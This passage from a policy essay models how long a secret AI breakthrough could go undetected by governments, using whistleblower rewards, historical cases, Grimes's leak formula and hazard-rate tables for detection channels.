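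The SEC's reward scheme is the usual model for paying informants. When a tip leads to penalties above $1 million, the informant receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The largest known award, made in 2023, was $279 million. Under the same rules, an informant who reported an AI breakthrough would receive nothing, because a lawful discovery produces no penalty. Even if failing to report a breakthrough were illegal, 30% of New York's maximum fine of $3 million would be $900,000, far less than the engineer's expected loss of $10 million.

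A government could instead pay a fixed sum from its own budget for the first report that its specialists confirm. Protecting the informant's equity would work even better. If the law prevented her company from cancelling it, she would avoid most of the $10 million loss, and a modest reward might be enough. She would still lose something if officials then restricted the method, because her 2% stake would be worth less.

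Supporters of rewards don't always mention the drawbacks. Founders who know that any colleague could earn several million dollars by talking will confide in fewer colleagues. Some people would also report too early, or report rivals. But foreign intelligence services can already offer an engineer money, whether or not her employer has broken a law, and if her own government offers her nothing, they will be the only bidders.

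Someone then has to judge what she says. Davis understood the first message about Pasechnik because he had spent years on the subject, and an official without that background might have filed it away. For an AI report, the office would want a person who has trained models and can ask which experiment surprised the team, what they tried that failed, and why the result could not be a scoring mistake. Unlike someone repeating a rumour, a person who has done the work can usually answer such questions at length.

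The office could also ask for evidence that reveals less than the code would. For example, it might send her new problems that no commercial model can solve and check whether she returns correct answers. Correct answers would suggest that her employer has an exceptional system without revealing how it works, but they would not show how little compute the training took. Using the system this way might also break her contract, so a law that protected her report would need to protect the test too.

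If the test succeeded, officials would be in much the same position as the inspectors in January 1991. They would have a good idea of what to look for, but their hosts might hide it. Dents in a steel door are hard to remove quickly, but a founder could delete a training log within minutes of the officials' arrival. The office would therefore want to ask the whistleblower before the visit which records exist and where the copies are.

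None of this helps with a discoverer who works alone. A friend or partner may notice that something has happened, but probably could not explain what, and would have no job to protect and no document to show. An investor or a company that rents out chips might know a little more. If the discoverer tells nobody, the only insider is the person keeping the secret, so no channel or reward can produce an informant.

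## How long a breakthrough could go unnoticed

A discoverer who tells nobody can still lose the secret, because somebody else may find the same method or notice its effects. It is hard to estimate how long that will take. In the cases so far, the detection lag has ranged from zero to sixteen years, and the reasons for the differences are more useful than the average lag.

### The cases side by side

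| Case | Who had it first | Who knew | How officials first heard | Lag for the home state | Lag for other governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1938 | Two chemists in Berlin | Anyone who read the journals | Physicists' letters and calls | Under 13 months, for a small programme | Britain 31 months, United States about 34, Soviet Union 45 |
| Calculation for a uranium-235 bomb, 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | The two of them | Their own memorandum | Just over a year | United States about 18 months, Soviet Union about 2½ years |
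| Public-key encryption, 1970 | GCHQ | Some of the agency's staff | The state made the discovery | None | Up to 6 years 5 months for the idea |
| Differential cryptanalysis, by 1974 | IBM | The design team and the NSA | Existing contact over DES | Little or none | Up to 16 years |
| Reasoning models, 2023 | OpenAI | An unknown number of staff | Press leak, then a company briefing | 7 to 9 months | Unknown, but the model came out after 10 months |
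| Reasoning models, 2024 | DeepSeek | Anyone who read its papers | Papers, then a popular app | Unknown | United States about 11 months |
| Encryption weaknesses, 2026 | AI companies | Selected staff | The companies' reports | Unknown | Unknown |
| Medicare break-in, 2026 | OpenAI | Nobody for 55 days | The company's email | Unknown | Australia 89 days |
| Soviet germ weapons, from 1973 | The Soviet state | Up to 65,000 staff, most of them only partly | A defector | None | 16 years for the full scale |

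The number of people who knew about a breakthrough is a poor guide to how long governments took to learn of it. Tens of thousands worked for the Soviet programme, yet Western governments underestimated it for sixteen years. Britain heard of the uranium-235 calculation almost at once from Frisch and Peierls, the only two people who had made it, who wanted the government to know. Governments usually learned quickly when the discoverer wanted them to know or already worked with officials, as IBM did.

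Understanding it could still take a long time. Britain needed more than a year to act on the memorandum. Fission and GRPO were public from the start, but the facts that showed their importance came later. Other delays were long because the people who understood the evidence could not reach anyone with power, or because telling a foreign government was treason.

No case in the table involves a small private team that tried to hide a new method. Such cases may be rare, or the teams may have succeeded. This is the case that matters most, but the historical record doesn't show how long such a team could go unnoticed, so any figure has to come from a guess or a model.

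### What the published estimates measure

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. In the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that a leading company typically has a new capability for about three to nine months before telling the public. He lists no supporting cases, but OpenAI's reasoning models roughly fit. If Q* worked by November 2023, the public waited ten months for o1.

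His guess is for the time until a public announcement, which differs from the detection lag. Officials may hear sooner, as they did from OpenAI, or may not believe the announcement. His guess also concerns companies that intend to announce something because they have customers to win.

Kokotajlo expects the gap to grow as AI becomes able to do most of the research. He thinks companies will divide their staff into sealed groups, and their leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down by the government. But he expects those leaders to tell the White House, because a president who first hears of the project from a whistleblower might stop it, while one who already supports it will see the whistleblower as a traitor. On this view, a few people around the president would know early, but Congress and most regulators would not. China would probably find out through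 spying. Kokotajlo points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

A large company could hide rapid progress for longer if AI systems replaced many of its researchers. It could monitor everything those systems did and erase their memories, which it can't do with employees. It could pay its bills by selling weaker models. There are good objections to this. Employees talk, investors want to see products, buildings the size of a small town show up in satellite pictures, and foreign agencies are already watching the big companies. Most of these objections would not apply to a team with ten chips.

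The AI Futures Project gives a much longer estimate in Plan A, its 2026 proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Both countries would move their AI chips into data centres that the other could inspect. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, reports that the group thinks inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. By the group's estimate, a government that secretly trained a military AI on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

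That decade is the time a cheat would need to succeed, which is different from the time others would need to notice. It is that long only because the plan treats chips as the main source of progress. Of today's 20.2 million advanced chips, 1.5% would be about 300,000, or 30,000 times as many as the ten that Byrnes thinks researchers would use. If ten chips were enough, limiting a cheat to 300,000 hidden chips would stop no one, and the calculation would miss a team that never had more than ten. Astral Codex Ten accepts that such agreements stop working once somebody can train a dangerous AI on a university department's hardware, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines.

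*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect AI methods from theft, comes closer to the question because it is about methods and not chips. It describes a method's "shelf life" as the time until something better replaces it or another group finds it independently. The study puts this at weeks for some methods and years for others, which is too wide a range to plan with.

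### Why twenty people could keep a secret for centuries, on paper

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He mainly wanted to show that thousands of scientists could not have faked the Moon landings or invented climate change. If N people know the secret and each has a chance p per year of giving it away, on purpose or by accident, the chance that it comes out within t years is about

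1 − exp(−pNt).

To estimate p, he used three secrets that insiders had exposed: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, unreliable forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. PRISM lasted about six years and he counted 30,000 people as involved, which gives a p of 4.09 × 10⁻⁶. The FBI case gives the highest value, 2.45 × 10⁻⁴.

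With twenty people, the lower value gives a 0.008% chance of exposure each year, so it would take about 8,500 years for the cumulative chance to reach 50%. The higher value gives 0.5% a year and about 140 years. Neither result is a credible forecast for a start-up.

The formula's weak point is N, the number of people who know the secret. For PRISM, Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff, although far fewer would have known about it. He did this deliberately, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt, but it makes p too low for a group in which everyone knows. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, p would be a hundred times higher. The choice of N also greatly changes the result for the Soviet germ weapons programme. With all 65,000 staff and the lowest p, the formula gives a chance above 97% that somebody would have exposed the programme within sixteen years. Counting only the share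 with full clearance at Vector reduces N to about 460 and the chance to 3%.

The three cases are also a biased sample, since all of them were exposed. Grimes concedes that this could make p too high, though he thinks his other choices more than offset it. Leaks may also have become more common. Swire (2015) argues in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* that secrets that once would have lasted 25 or 50 years now tend to come out sooner because of changes in information technology.

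AI companies leak much more than the formula suggests. Reporters heard of Q* within weeks of the discovery, if Altman's hint about its date was right. If 500 people at OpenAI knew, even one leak a year would require a p of 0.002, eight times Grimes's highest value. His exact formula replaces pN with 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The two are almost equal for a small group, but the exact version never exceeds one exposure a year, however many people know, so it could not describe a company that leaked every month.

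Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give several reasons why AI methods are hard to contain. The same method may exist in code, documents, slides for executives and many people's memories. Some of the most valuable ideas are also short. Experts at the RAND workshop said somebody could give away an idea like the Transformer's attention mechanism while talking casually at a party. They also thought attackers at every skill level had a good chance of getting secrets from people, including employees who said too much at conferences.

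The penalties differ too. An NSA contractor who talks about surveillance risks prison, while an AI engineer can take a job with a competitor and bring everything he remembers. Reporters who cover the AI industry also print partial leaks, such as the Q* story, whereas Grimes counted only leaks that ended the secret.

A team of twenty has fewer of these weaknesses. It makes no slides for distant executives, loses fewer people to competitors and attracts no reporters. Its leak rate is probably well above what Grimes's values imply and well below OpenAI's. But the formula leaves out everyone outside the group, and outsiders ended both cryptography secrets.

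### Adding the channels together

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. If a government can hear of a breakthrough through several independent channels, each with a constant rate, the rates add up:

H = leak + rediscovery + disclosure + espionage + visible effects.

The chance that some official has received the first indication by time t is then 1 − exp(−Ht), and the median wait is ln 2 / H, or about 0.69 / H. The annual rates below are illustrative.

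| Channel | Company that is not hiding much | Small team that conceals its method |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Independent rediscovery | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Voluntary disclosure | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Espionage | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Visible effects | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Median wait | 8 months | 26 months |
| Chance of notice within one month | 8% | 3% |

There is data only for the rediscovery rate. In the four cryptographic examples, outsiders took about 29 years in total to make four rediscoveries, or about 0.14 a year. The rate for AI could be much higher or lower. A rediscovery counts here only if the second group publishes it or tells an official.

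The espionage rates are especially uncertain. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report whose authors heard of one leading American company that had lost intellectual property in an attack on its AI data centre. Victims and thieves both have reasons to keep quiet about other thefts, so this case shows only that the rate isn't zero. Mulligan thinks AI may make electronic communications less secure, so the rate may also rise.

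The eight-month median falls within the seven to nine months that officials waited for OpenAI's briefing. This doesn't confirm the model, because the rates in the first column are guesses, and slightly different ones would have given six months or twelve.

The second column is more informative about where news of a hidden method would come from. Each channel's share of the total is also the chance that it produces the first indication. For the small team, that chance is 47% for independent rediscovery, 25% for visible effects, 12.5% for voluntary disclosure, about 9% for leaks and 6% for espionage.

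It also shows which improvements would help. Doubling the espionage rate from 0.02 to 0.04 would shorten the median by about a month and a half. If a trusted contact point and a good safe harbour raised voluntary disclosure to the 0.30 assumed for the company, the median would fall from 26 months to 14. That assumption is generous, because a team that conceals its method has already decided not to disclose it. Kokotajlo's proposals, such as a public list of companies' best internal test scores, would increase disclosure by companies that took part but would not affect a team nobody had heard of.

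The total detection rate differs between governments because they don't all have the same channels. The home state can't easily spy on the team, and without espionage its rate would be 0.30 a year and its median time to detection 28 months. A rival can't expect voluntary disclosure, so its rate would be 0.28 and its median 30 months. Losing disclosure would slow the rival much more in the company's case, where disclosure is the largest single channel. Its median would rise from 8 months to 12 unless its spies were better than the table assumes.

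The wait could also be much longer than the median. With a total of 0.32, there is a 20% chance that no official has heard anything after five years.

### From the first indication to belief

The model so far ends when an indication reaches an official, but the official may not understand it. Recognition came five days after the indication in the Medicare case, about five months after the first press report on Sverdlovsk, and eleven months after the GRPO paper.

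If officials always took three months to reach a conclusion, the medians would become 11 and 29 months. The chance of recognition within one month would be zero in both columns, however alert the spies and insiders were.

Some indications are also false alarms, and officials who receive a hundred of these for every real one, as in the earlier example of an intelligence screen, will dismiss some real ones. If they believe half of all true indications, and new ones keep arriving at the same rate, the effective rate halves and the medians double to about 17 and 52 months, not counting time for investigation. Training the people who read the reports could therefore save the government more time than a better source of reports. Raising the share they believe from a half to three-quarters would cut the small team's median from about 52 months to 35.

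### Where the assumptions fail

The channels affect one another. A rumour makes reporters ask questions, the questions attract spies, and a published hint shows other researchers where to look. These effects don't change the time until the first indication, because they come after it. They do help officials recognise the breakthrough, since officials are more likely to believe a rumour when two or three more follow.

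A more serious problem is that one decision can lower every rate at once, because a team that is careful about its computers is usually also careful about what it publishes and whom it hires. A government does not know in advance which kind of discoverer it faces. If the company in the first column and the small team in the second are equally likely, the median wait is 14 months. After a year without news, the chance that the discoverer is the concealing team rises from 50% to 66%, and after two years to 80%.

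A breakthrough that is still hidden after two years is probably well hidden, because across all possible discoverers, the easy cases come out early. This contradicts Grimes's model, which a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, describes as memoryless, meaning that a secret is as likely to come out next month whether it is a week old or ten years old. That may be true of one group with a fixed leak rate, but it does not hold across all possible discoverers. Officials who have heard nothing for a long time should not conclude that news is due.

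The chance of detection also changes over time. At first only a few people know of the result, and they may not see that it is important. The system has had no effects outside the laboratory, and foreign intelligence services have had no reason to look. The best of these services have more than a thousand staff and can run operations that last for years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* But an operation that takes years to prepare produces nothing in its first month. As the team grows and uses its system more, every channel becomes more likely to reveal the breakthrough.

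Grimes allowed for such changes in a *Correction* (2016) that he published five weeks after his original paper. In place of a constant rate multiplied by time, it adds up the rate at each moment:

chance of exposure by time t = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds),

where h(s) is the rate at time s. Suppose the small team's total rate starts at zero and rises steadily, reaching 0.32 after one year and 0.64 after two, so that its average over two years is the same as before. The median wait hardly changes, at 25 months instead of 26. But the chance of notice within the first month falls from 3% to 0.1%, and within six months from 15% to 4%. The constant-rate model is thus a fair guide to a slow discoverer and far too hopeful about a fast one.

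### How fast the discoverer moves

A two-year lag matters to a government only if, in that time, the discoverer reaches a result the government can no longer respond to. Other countries lost little during GCHQ's six-year lead in public-key encryption, because nobody could yet make practical use of it. But Byrnes allows at most two years for the whole path to superintelligence.

The next table gives the chance of that for the two totals used above, if the rates are constant. The last two columns are for the case where officials need three months to recognise what they have been told.

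| Time from first demonstration to that result | Company noticed in time | Small team noticed in time | Company recognised in time | Small team recognised in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2% | 0.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 month | 8% | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 39% | 15% | 22% | 8% |
| 2 years | 86% | 47% | 83% | 43% |
| 10 years | Over 99% | 96% | Over 99% | 96% |

Officials also need time to act. After Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States took about six months to authorise a formal protest. If a government needs three months to recognise a breakthrough and six to act, and the discoverer needs two years, the first indication has to arrive within 15 months. The chance of that is 71% for the company and 33% for the small team.

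If Byrnes's critic Ryan is right that a large, expensive version would come first, the estimates for the small team are too low. Governments would know what to look for, and more researchers would be searching for the cheaper version, so the rediscovery rate would rise. If Byrnes is right, the early results will look too dull for anyone to leak, steal or report, so it is more realistic to assume a rate that starts near zero.

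Speed may affect the rates as well as the deadline. Members of a team that finishes in a month have little time to quarrel, change jobs or talk to a friend in government, and the team might not need to hire anyone if its system can do the work. But a system that improves that quickly could have dramatic effects if the team lets it act outside the laboratory. Officials might learn of those effects within days, though whether that is soon enough depends on what the system does first.

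The model can also be used to calculate the detection rate a government would need. For a 90% chance of noticing the discoverer within two years, the total rate must be about 1.15 a year, between three and four times what the table assumes for a concealing team. Better contacts, protection for informants and specialists who read obscure papers might together achieve that. For a 90% chance within one month, the government's channels would have to produce about 28 indications of the secret a year, or one every 13 days on average, starting on the day of the first demonstration.
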